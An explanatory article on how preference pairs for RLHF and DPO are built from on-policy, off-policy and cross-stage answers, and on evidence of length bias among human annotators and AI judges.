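# Length Bias and On-Policy versus Off-Policy Preference Data in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

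## What are preference pairs, and how do they train a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on judgments of its answers. An annotator, usually a person but now often another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up a preference pair. Researchers first developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots, and it became widely known through ChatGPT in late 2022. It is useful because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to write a formula for one. The length of the answers and which model produced them can strongly affect what a model learns from a pair.

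### From a pretrained model to a pair

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, mostly from the web. It continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, gives the name George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, answers in two sentences and stops.

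The first step of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Developers save versions of the policy during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint, or training stage.

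The next step is to collect the pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) details the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. The training used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for SFT, 33,000 prompts for comparisons, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the final reinforcement learning stage. About 40 contractors did the labelling. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is an efficient way to get pairs because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Two labellers agreed on the winner about 73% of the time, so the label depended on the labeller in more than a quarter of comparisons.

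### Fitting a reward model

Training produces many answers that no annotator reads. To score them, developers fit a reward model to the preference pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

A label is a choice, though, and the reward model outputs a score, so the two need a link. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is the logistic function of their score difference:

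P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose A scores 1.405 and B scores 1. The difference is 0.405, e^(−0.405) is about 0.667, and 1 / (1 + 0.667) is about 0.60. The model therefore predicts that an annotator will choose A 60% of the time, which is odds of three to two. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of about 2.2 gives 90%. The absolute scores have no meaning, since adding 100 to both would leave the prediction unchanged. This let Ouyang and colleagues shift their scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.

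Developers fit the scores by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example above, this loss is 0.51 if the annotator picked A and 0.92 if the annotator picked B. If 60 of 100 annotators pick A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by 0.405.

A score difference therefore measures how consistently annotators choose A, which is not quite the same as how much better A is. A difference of 0.405 could mean that every annotator finds A slightly better and chooses it 60% of the time, or that 60% of annotators love A and the other 40% strongly dislike it.

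### Optimising the policy against the scores

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy to produce high-scoring answers. Developers add a brake, because the reward model is only reliable on answers resembling those it learned from. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is to choose the policy π that maximises

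average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer sampled from π, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the SFT model where training began. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. To compute it, take answers from π, take the logarithm of how much more probable each is under π than under π_ref, and average.

The number β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. The larger β is, the more reward the policy must gain to justify a given departure. When β is small, the optimiser can move the policy further towards high-scoring answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

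This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The new policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β). Moving the reward inside the logarithm in the KL term turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is that distribution.

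A smaller β makes the policy favor the higher-scoring answer more strongly. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give answers A and B, and A scores 0.405 higher, as in the earlier example. At β = 1, A becomes 1.5 times as likely as B, so A's share of the two answers is 60%, matching the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 4.05, so A becomes about 57 times as likely as B and its share rises to 98%. Because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, an answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its score.

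Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which takes far too much computation, so developers approximate the solution by sampling. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017), the policy generates a batch of answers and trains on it several times. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores higher than a second network, the value function, predicted. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, 64 in the paper's experiments, and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

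In best-of-N selection, the model produces N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top-scoring one. This requires no policy training. If developers then fine-tune the model on these top-scoring answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can run backwards. Solve it for the reward and you get

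r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward. That reward is determined by how much more likely the policy makes each answer than the reference does, plus a term, β log Z(x), that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.

That leaves direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs with no separate reward model. Write r̂(y) for the first term, β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). This is the implicit reward. The loss is

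−log σ( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) )

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but the policy takes the place of the reward model. Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a stronger push on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, so it can improve even when both probabilities fall. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling further.

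Standard DPO samples no new answers during training. It learns only from pairs collected beforehand, so it matters a good deal where the answers in them came from.

### On-policy, off-policy, online and offline

In an on-policy pair, both answers come from the current policy. In an off-policy pair, at least one answer comes from another source, such as an older checkpoint, another model or a person. A cross-stage pair is an off-policy pair whose answers come from two training stages of the same model, such as the SFT model and a checkpoint after a round of RLHF.

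Online training samples new answers from the policy as it changes, while offline training uses a fixed set of pairs. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rightly distinguishes "online" from "on-policy", although people often treat them as synonyms. "On-policy" describes where the answers came from, whereas "online" means that new ones are collected during training.

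The original DPO recipe shows why both distinctions are needed. Developers sample two answers per prompt from the SFT model, have annotators label them, and train the SFT model on the labeled pairs. The pairs are on-policy at the first update. But the training is offline, so the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, and they become more off-policy with every step. *DeepSeekMath* classes DPO as an offline method because its answers come from the initial SFT model rather than the "real-time policy".

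Pipelines with a reward model are harder to classify, because answers enter at two points. PPO scores fresh samples from the policy, so that part is online. But the reward model that does the scoring learned from pairs collected earlier. For InstructGPT, most of those comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from PPO policies. Stiennon and colleagues mixed sources more freely, with summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines. Calling RLHF "on-policy" because it uses PPO leaves all of this out. (The same paper uses "offline" in yet another sense, for collecting labels in large batches between rounds of retraining.)

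Practitioners also use "on-policy" more loosely than reinforcement-learning theorists do. In theory, the data for an update must come from the most recent version of the policy. PPO departs slightly from this rule, because the policy has already changed by the second pass over a batch. The term is even looser for preference data. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes it as meaning that the answers come from the current family of models, often a recent checkpoint. With Tülu 3, the term was used more broadly still, for a dataset in which some answers came from the model in training and the rest from a larger pool of other models.

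The loose sense of "on-policy" is good enough for many engineering purposes. It causes trouble when we ask what a label measures, because a dataset can be on-policy in this sense and still contain cross-stage pairs. There are now more opportunities for such pairs, because models go through more rounds of training and each round leaves another checkpoint that can supply answers. InstructGPT went through three steps, Llama 2 went through five rounds of RLHF, and the leading models of 2026 go through many more.

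### What a label leaves out

Length correlation is the observed tendency of chosen or highly scored answers to be longer, whatever the cause. Length bias is a preference for longer answers that their content does not justify, and an annotator, a reward model or a policy can have it. A correlation alone doesn't establish a bias, because a longer summary of a Reddit post can cover more of the post, and an annotator who prefers it may be rewarding coverage. Stiennon and colleagues treat length as a confounding factor, since the right length depends on how much the reader values brevity. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, but finding it in a particular dataset requires separating the effect of length from the effect of content.

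A preference label records which answer won but not why, and the pairs themselves rarely reveal the reason. Suppose the winning answer is more accurate, forty words longer, and from a later checkpoint that often opens with a friendly sentence. The annotator may have cared only about accuracy. If these three features occur together throughout the dataset, a reward model or a policy trained with DPO can lower its loss by favoring any of them. More pairs of the same kind won't help, but pairs that separate the features would, such as a short accurate answer against a long wrong one. The problem is worst when the later checkpoint wins most of the time, because then everything that training changed between the two checkpoints predicts the label, including changes that didn't improve the answers.

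## Where do the two answers in a pair come from?

Whether accuracy, length and a friendly opening go together in a dataset depends a lot on where its collectors got the answers. They can sample one model twice, sample two versions of a model, or draw on a pool of unrelated models. They can also pair a strong model with a weak one and label the strong model's answer as preferred without using an annotator. The best-known datasets combine several of these approaches, so the labels within one dataset can mean quite different things.

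### One policy, sampled twice

A policy can give different answers to the same prompt, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Two answers sampled from the same policy reflect the same training and tendencies. One may be longer or contain a mistake that the other doesn't, but these differences arise by chance, not because one answer came from a more heavily trained model.

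The first part of Anthropic's helpfulness data is close to a pure case. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two replies. For the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in this "base" part, both replies came from one 52-billion-parameter model. Anthropic had trained it to behave as though its prompt contained examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. (Smaller models wrote a very small share of the replies in the data as a whole.)

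A rule can replace the annotator. On a maths problem, a developer can sample one model several times, check the final answers, and label a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Lambert describes another version for instructions that a program can check. The developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without the letter condition. The first poem becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one, and the training prompt includes the condition. The same model writes both poems, but the developer deliberately makes them differ by changing the prompt.

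Choosing the correct solution and rejecting the incorrect one does not guarantee that a model learns mainly from correctness. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) sampled solutions from Nemotron-4B and built pairs in all four combinations of correct and incorrect, including a reversed set in which the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. It then trained a larger model, Nemotron-8B, on each set with DPO. Reversing the correct-over-incorrect pairs lowered the score only from 57.26% to 56.63%, so the larger model must have learned mostly from something other than which answer was correct. These pairs were also off-policy, even though one model wrote both solutions, because a different model trained on them.

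### Versions of the same model

OpenAI's summarisation data is the best-documented mixture. Stiennon and colleagues list how many comparisons each pair of sources contributed to their final reward models. The rows add up to 64,709 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 64,832 in the released dataset:

- 28,242 (44%) set a summary by the person who wrote the Reddit post against a model's summary.
- 26,831 (41%) compared two samples from the same policy.
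- 9,636 (15%) compared samples from two different policies.

The last group includes cross-stage pairs, such as 395 between the final 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and a version of it after PPO. It also includes 785 comparisons between best-of-128 and best-of-256 summaries. The same supervised model wrote both summaries and the same reward model selected them, so the only systematic difference is the number of candidates it selected from. The KL divergence from the supervised model is 3.9 for best-of-128 and 4.5 for best-of-256. An annotator who consistently picks the best-of-256 summary is choosing more of whatever the reward model scores highly, whether good or bad.

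Most of the same-policy pairs were off-policy by the time of the final 1.3-billion-parameter PPO run. Only 1,051 of them came from the supervised model that run started from. Another 8,665 came from earlier PPO policies, and most of the rest came from supervised models that OpenAI had since replaced. Stiennon and colleagues say that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose what seemed best at the time.

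Anthropic collected its data in a more orderly sequence of three parts. After the base part came 52,000 helpfulness comparisons of best-of-N replies from the original model. A reward model trained on the base data chose each reply, usually from 16 samples. The last part, called "online", has 22,000 comparisons of replies from a succession of RLHF models, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. The two replies shown to a crowdworker could come from one model or from two, and Anthropic often had several RLHF models running at once in this last phase. The online part therefore contains both same-policy and cross-stage pairs, but Bai and colleagues do not give the proportions.

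OpenAI's released files identify the policy that wrote each summary, so researchers can group the summaries by policy. Anthropic's files keep the three parts of the data separate, but each record contains only a chosen dialogue and a rejected one, without model names. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the release whether crowdworkers favoured the newer model in the online part.

Meta made the mixed pair its standard procedure with *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers, which Meta sampled from different model variants at varying temperatures to make them more diverse. Annotators also marked how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last, with more than half of the total arriving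 in the final four. Meta did not release the comparisons, and outsiders can't tell whether "model variants" means successive checkpoints, different sizes or different training recipes.

The average answer in the Llama 2 data grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. This average covers both chosen and rejected answers, so its growth does not show that annotators preferred longer ones. Over the same weeks, Meta kept replacing the models, brought in more annotators, and asked them to move from simple prompts to harder ones. Because these changes happened together, it is impossible to tell from the batch averages how much each affected answer length.

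### A pool of models and a judge

Developers without a series of their own checkpoints can use answers from other developers' models. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives a full recipe, adapted from an earlier public dataset called UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the Allen Institute for AI randomly picked four models from a pool of open and proprietary models of different sizes and families. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a randomly picked lower-rated answer became the rejected one.

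Because the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three, the quality gap varies from pair to pair. Suppose the four average ratings are 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2. The chosen answer is the 4.5, but the rejected one could be nearly as good or clearly bad, and the binary label is the same either way. The two models behind a pair can also differ in almost any respect, including knowledge, formatting and usual answer length. GPT-4o's preferences also affect the pairs, since it supplies every rating.

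The Tülu 3 data contains 96,911 pairs labelled "off-policy" and 19,444 labelled "on-policy", in the broad sense mentioned earlier. In each "on-policy" pair, Tülu 3's own SFT model wrote one answer and a model from the pool wrote the other. These pairs make up about 7% of the 271,409 pairs in the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model. They are also unusual because only one answer in each has the habits of the model being trained.

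People can replace the AI judge. *IndoPref* (2025) is an Indonesian dataset of 4,099 human judgments on answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Aya Expanse 8B. This removes the AI judge's biases, but the two answers still come from models that differ in many ways.

### A strong model against a weak one

The newest way of building pairs uses no judge. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI trained a "Think" model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its DPO data covers 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer, and Qwen3 0.6B, a model from the same family with about a fiftieth of the parameters, wrote the rejected one. The label depends on which model is stronger overall rather than on a comparison of the two answers, so on some prompts the rejected answer may well be the better one.

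The developers did this because further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers made their model worse. They turned to delta learning, which holds that the contrast between two answers matters more than the quality of either, and found that the same answers became useful once paired with much worse ones. They also could not easily repeat the Tülu 3 recipe, because there were too few open models that write out their reasoning to fill a pool.

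What DPO learns from such pairs has a neat mathematical form. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write π_w for the distribution of chosen answers and π_l for the distribution of rejected ones. If the two answers to a prompt are independent draws from these distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

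The independence assumption is often doubtful, but it suits strong–weak pairs because the two models answer separately. Here π_w is roughly Qwen3 32B and π_l is Qwen3 0.6B. If β = 1 and the large model is four times as likely as the small one to give a certain answer, the formula multiplies that answer's weight under the reference policy by four. The multiplier is the same whether the large model gives the answer more often because it is correct or because it ends with a tidy summary. Real training stops well before this optimum, but the formula gives the direction in which the pairs push the policy.

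Cleaning the data can add further differences. The Olmo 3 developers removed chosen answers that failed their filters, including a filter for answers in which the model identifies itself as another developer's model. They did not filter the rejected answers, because they thought a flawed one might provide a useful contrast. This is reasonable, but answers in which the model calls itself Qwen should then appear almost entirely among the rejected ones.

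One remedy is to use several models on each side. The dataset behind *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) includes pairs whose chosen answers come from three models, among them Mistral-7B-Instruct, and whose rejected answers come from three others, among them Yi-6B-Chat. This is meant to make it harder for training to rely on spurious features, which predict the label without making an answer better. If the three models behind the chosen answers contribute equally, a quirk unique to one of them appears in only a third of those answers, but training could still rely on a quirk that all three share.

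For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers kept the strong–weak pairs and added pairs judged by a GPT model, along with 10,000 prompts for synthetic multi-turn conversations. They also favoured shorter answers because they had seen that such pipelines often promote verbosity.

### Why collectors mix their sources

Even if two samples from one policy make the cleanest comparison, collectors often use something else, mainly because the samples are often too alike to rank. In the OpenAI project, labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers comparing two samples from one RL policy, to about 85%, for the most proficient comparing a supervised model's summary with the human-written one. Labeller skill explains part of that gap. But the researchers' agreement with each other also rose from about 65%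 on the first kind of pair to about 80% on the second, so much of the gap must come from the pairs themselves.

When two answers are close in quality, the label is mostly noise, and a reward model can do little with it. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time on helpfulness pairs rated "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time on near-ties, which is barely better than chance. DPO has the same difficulty. Pan and colleagues point out that it has no learning signal when the chosen and rejected distributions coincide, which happens if annotators pick at random between two samples from one policy. Pairing answers from different model variants only delays the problem. Meta did this for every pair, and near-ties still took up a growing share of its data as the models improved.

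Anthropic kept a comparison only if the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Such close calls are presumably more common between two samples from the same model, so this filter probably removed more same-model pairs than cross-stage pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

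Preference data can also go stale, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy starts writing differently. Meta therefore collected new comparisons from its latest models before each round of tuning. *WebGPT* (2021) reports a possibly related result for an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web. Its reward model learned mainly from a policy trained to imitate people and from best-of-N selection on top of that policy. Choosing the best of 64 answers won 68% of comparisons against the imitation policy, while reinforcement learning added little. The paper suggests, as one possible explanation, that the reward model may have been harder for best-of-N selection to exploit because its training data already included answers chosen that way.

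However, new data rarely replaces old data. OpenAI trained each new reward model on every label collected so far, and Anthropic trained its online models on all three parts of its dataset. Human labels cost too much to throw away, so each round adds answers from another version of the model to the dataset. Lambert's account of buying such data suggests this mixture is nearly unavoidable. A typical contract delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, and vendors book annotators for maths and coding weeks ahead. If a team's model performs poorly halfway through the contract, the team may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

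Some mixed pairs exist because developers needed the comparison for another purpose. Anthropic ran several RLHF models at once, partly to monitor progress, and added the resulting comparisons to its training data. OpenAI included pairs of a supervised model's summary and a human-written one in most of its batches to check whether labellers' standards were drifting. This helps explain why human-written summaries appear in 44% of the data.

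The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that off-policy data is generally easier to get than on-policy data, because public datasets already exist, and that it tends to be more diverse.

### What is not public

Outsiders know much less about the leading laboratories' current data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. He also reports that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Without knowing that balance or which checkpoints supplied the answers, an outsider cannot say how much of a frontier model's preference data consists of cross-stage pairs. Lambert does reproduce one hint, a screen on which ChatGPT showed him answers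 from two different test versions and asked which he preferred. The answers were very similar in content. He notes that companies may use such choices for training or only for evaluation, depending on the application.

The published recipes at least allow a list of what a label could be recording under each construction.

| Construction | What varies within a pair | What the label can reflect |
|---|---|---|
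| Two samples from one policy, with a judge | Content, wording and length, by chance | The judge's view of those differences, with a lot of noise when the samples are close |
| Two samples from one model, with a rule such as "correct beats incorrect" | Whether the answer passes the check, and anything that tends to go with passing | Passing the check, or features that accompany it |
| Two training stages of one model, with a judge | Chance differences, plus everything that training changed between the stages | Better answers, or any habit that the later stage picked up |
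| A human-written answer and a model's answer, with a judge | Author, style, length and typical mistakes | Quality, or a liking for one kind of author |
| A pool of models, ranked by a person or an AI | Knowledge, model family, size, layout and length | Quality as the judge sees it, or a liking for one model's style |
| A strong model and a weak one, with the strong model always chosen | Everything that separates the two models | Which model wrote the answer |

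## Do annotators prefer longer answers?

In most of the human-labelled datasets that researchers have checked, annotators choose the longer answer somewhat more than half the time. This doesn't settle whether they have a length bias, because they may choose longer answers for their length or for the additional content.

Suppose a user asks how to reset a router, and an annotator picks a 140-word answer over a 60-word one.

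The annotator may have chosen the longer answer because of its length, after skimming both and assuming the longer one was more thorough. In that case, adding 80 words of filler to the short answer would have changed the choice.

Annotators may choose longer answers only because those answers also tend to be better. Suppose a stronger model wrote the long answer and described the reset button correctly, while a weaker model got it wrong. The stronger model also tends to write more, but the annotator would have chosen its answer at any length.

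Alternatively, the longer answer may be better because of its additional content. The extra 80 words tell the user to write down the current settings first. The annotator finds this advice useful, and including it makes the answer longer.

The label is identical in each case. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, show formally why labels can't always separate such explanations. They suppose that an annotator can respond to two things. One is how well each answer serves the prompt. The other is what they call an artifact, a feature such as length or bold type that anyone can see in the answers without reading the prompt. In a simplified version of their model,

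log-odds of choosing the first answer = b_S · S + b_A · A

where S is the first answer's lead in quality and A is its lead in length. Now let the two leads always be equal, so that A = S. An annotator who cares only about quality (b_S = 1, b_A = 0) and one who only counts words (b_S = 0, b_A = 1) will then make the same choice with the same probability on every pair.

Real data is less extreme, since some good answers are short. An analyst could compare long and short answers of equal quality, but there is no measure of quality that doesn't come from the same annotators. *RRM* instead proposes presenting the two answers with an unrelated prompt. Neither answer is useful for that prompt, so any remaining preference must come from the artifacts. This is a good test for a preference for bold type, but it is less convincing for length, because the amount of detail a reader wants depends on the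 question.

### How often the longer answer wins

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the rule "always pick the longer answer" agrees with the labels in three datasets. It agreed with 55.7% of 19,600 human comparisons from the WebGPT project. With that many pairs, chance would typically move the figure by less than half a point, so the preference for longer answers is real, but the rule is only slightly better than random guessing.

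On 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, the rule matched the labels 59.6% of the time. These labels come from upvotes. Voters weren't asked to compare the two answers, and an answer might get more votes just because it appeared first.

The highest figure, 63.1%, comes from 40,000 dialogue pairs made without annotators by a method called RLCD. A model wrote the two answers in each pair under different instructions, such as an added request to be unhelpful, and RLCD labeled the answer written under the better instruction as the better one. The figure therefore doesn't measure annotators' preferences and shows only that answers written under the better instruction tended to be longer.

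Anthropic's crowdworkers seem to have preferred longer answers about as often as WebGPT's labellers did. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a public selection of Anthropic's dialogue data with a test set of 5,000 pairs, and the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of cases. But according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen texts in Anthropic's data average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of only about three words. The two results are compatible because the 58% figure doesn't measure how much longer the chosen answers were. The averages probably also include the earlier turns of each conversation, which both texts share. If so, the 16-character difference is a larger fraction of the reply the crowdworker was judging than of the full text.

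Annotators' preference for longer answers looks stronger when the lengths differ a lot. *BA-DPO* (2026) analysed MultiPref, a human-labelled dataset that keeps each annotator's judgment separate. Of the 30,847 judgments that weren't ties, 58.7% compared answers where one had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Annotators favoured the longer answer in 73% of those.

Unlike this 73%, WebGPT's 55.7% includes pairs whose answers are nearly the same length, where length can hardly matter. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that MultiPref's annotators are far more biased. If MultiPref's pairs closer in length split evenly, the longer answer would win in about 64% of all pairs.

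In Bradley–Terry terms, a 55.7% share corresponds to a score difference of 0.23, and a 73% share corresponds to a difference of 0.99. *BA-DPO* gives 0.99 as its estimate of the annotators' length bias. But this is only the 73% share converted to a score difference, so it includes the effect of anything the longer answers did better, such as covering a point that the shorter ones missed.

The most recent human labels come from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compared documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. The model had been told to make each document excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers chose the document meant to be better in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. That document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the longer document won about 67% of the time.

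| Dataset | Size | Who or what supplied the label | How often the longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons | 19,600 pairs | People | 55.7% |
| Anthropic dialogues (a public selection) | 5,000 test pairs | People | 58% |
| Stack Exchange | 100,000 pairs | People's upvotes | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 40,000 pairs | The instruction given to the model | 63.1% |
| JudgmentBench | 1,530 judgments | Lawyers | About 67% |
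| MultiPref | 30,847 judgments, of which 58.7% count here | People | 73%, where one answer was at least 1.5 times longer |

Much of the spread in this table may come from differences in the answers rather than in the annotators. As the previous section described, collectors pair models of different strength or ask one model to write well and then badly. If the better answers are also longer, the longer answer will win more often even when every annotator ignores length. The JudgmentBench documents are an extreme case, because the instruction to produce better work nearly always led to a longer document.

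### Experiments that change the length

Yang and colleagues ran a follow-up to address this problem, and it is the nearest thing here to an experiment on people. Twelve of the lawyers judged pairs they had judged before. The excellent document was unchanged, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker one under the same weaker instruction, with a word target that reversed the gap in length. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target was 1,400.

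Over 300 such judgments, the excellent document's win rate among lawyers fell from 70.3% to 43.7% once its rival was longer. The drop was larger against intermediate work (74.4% to 42.8%) than against good work (64.2% to 45.0%).

Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into two parts with a simple model. Let L be what the excellent document gains from being longer, and let Q be what it gains from everything else. Then

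win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting one from the other gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage is therefore associated with length. The estimate is rough because it is based on twelve people, and the 95% interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points. It also assumes that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

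L is not necessarily a bias, as the paper stresses. A model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 must add content, and some of that content may be useful. Completeness was even one of the six qualities that the original instructions varied. L therefore combines the effect of length itself with the value of the added content, so the two-thirds is probably closer to an upper limit on length bias in this study than to an estimate of it.

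One result does suggest that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made little difference. The higher-quality document won 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (3 to 337 words), 70.7% in the third quarter of the data, and 65.7% when the gap was largest (962 words or more). If the lawyers were rewarding each additional point a document made, larger gaps should have produced clearer wins. They could instead have noticed which document was longer and used that to settle close decisions. They could also have preferred more text up to a limit, then grown tired of reading.

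A cleaner experiment would keep the content fixed and add only filler. Researchers have mostly done this with AI judges, which cost less than human annotators. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka et al., 2023) describes an early test in which researchers repeated some items in a list and asked a judge to compare the padded list with the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. Length, or at least the number of items, was clearly a cause of the preference in GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.

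In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 more thoroughly by having it answer 805 typical user requests under various instructions, then judge each result against its ordinary answer. More often than not, GPT-4 preferred a single copy of an answer to the same answer pasted three times, which is longer but adds no information. Answers stuffed with broad, unrelated details also lost. But GPT-4's answers beat its ordinary ones when it had been asked for detail, and lost to them when it had been asked to be concise.

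They conclude that length matters mainly through the amount of information in an answer, which they call information mass. They treat an answer's quality as proportional to the sum of information mass and desirability, which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. For GPT-4, this supports the view that length reflects quality, since longer answers won when the extra words added new information and lost when they didn't.

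Hu and colleagues assume that the parts can be summed, but their experiments only show that each part matters. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the request. A page of surprising facts about the wrong subject would score well on this measure without being useful. The padding was also crude, since an answer pasted three times is much easier to spot than a polite restatement of the question followed by a closing summary.

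Newer model judges differ in whether they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges on pairs where one answer had added filler and pairs where one answer had its ending cut off. Most of the five leaned towards longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise ones. All five preferred complete answers to truncated ones, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. Preferring the longer answer is not always a bias, since on the truncated pairs it is the right choice.

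Another approach is to leave the answers unedited and look only at pairs of equal quality. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with spoken answers, using AI models that process audio to choose between answers rated as ties. Every model favoured the longer recording. Ties made up only about 20% of the data, so the effect on the overall ranking of models was small. Tied answers may not be exactly equal in quality, but using only ties removes the large quality differences that otherwise accompany length.

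### Do AI judges lean further than people?

AI judges now supply so many labels that it matters whether they exaggerate the human preference for longer answers or merely copy it. Saito and colleagues studied both human and AI judgments. They first had a small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers in both orders, and they counted a pair as a draw if its verdict changed with the order. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Because every answer came from the same policy, the longer ones can't have won by coming from a stronger model, though they may still have been better.

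The comparison with people used Anthropic's dialogues, where people also leaned towards longer answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one. The paper's proposed measure is the difference between these two rates of disagreement, which was 33 percentage points for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-3.5.

This is decent evidence that GPT-4 favored longer answers more than the crowdworkers did, but its score of 33 points overstates the difference, because noise in the human labels can produce a positive score on its own. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs and people pick the better answer 70% of the time. A perfect judge would then disagree with people in 39% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and 22% of the pairs where they chose the longer one, so it would score 17 points without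 any bias. How much of GPT-4's score comes from this noise depends on how noisy Anthropic's labels are.

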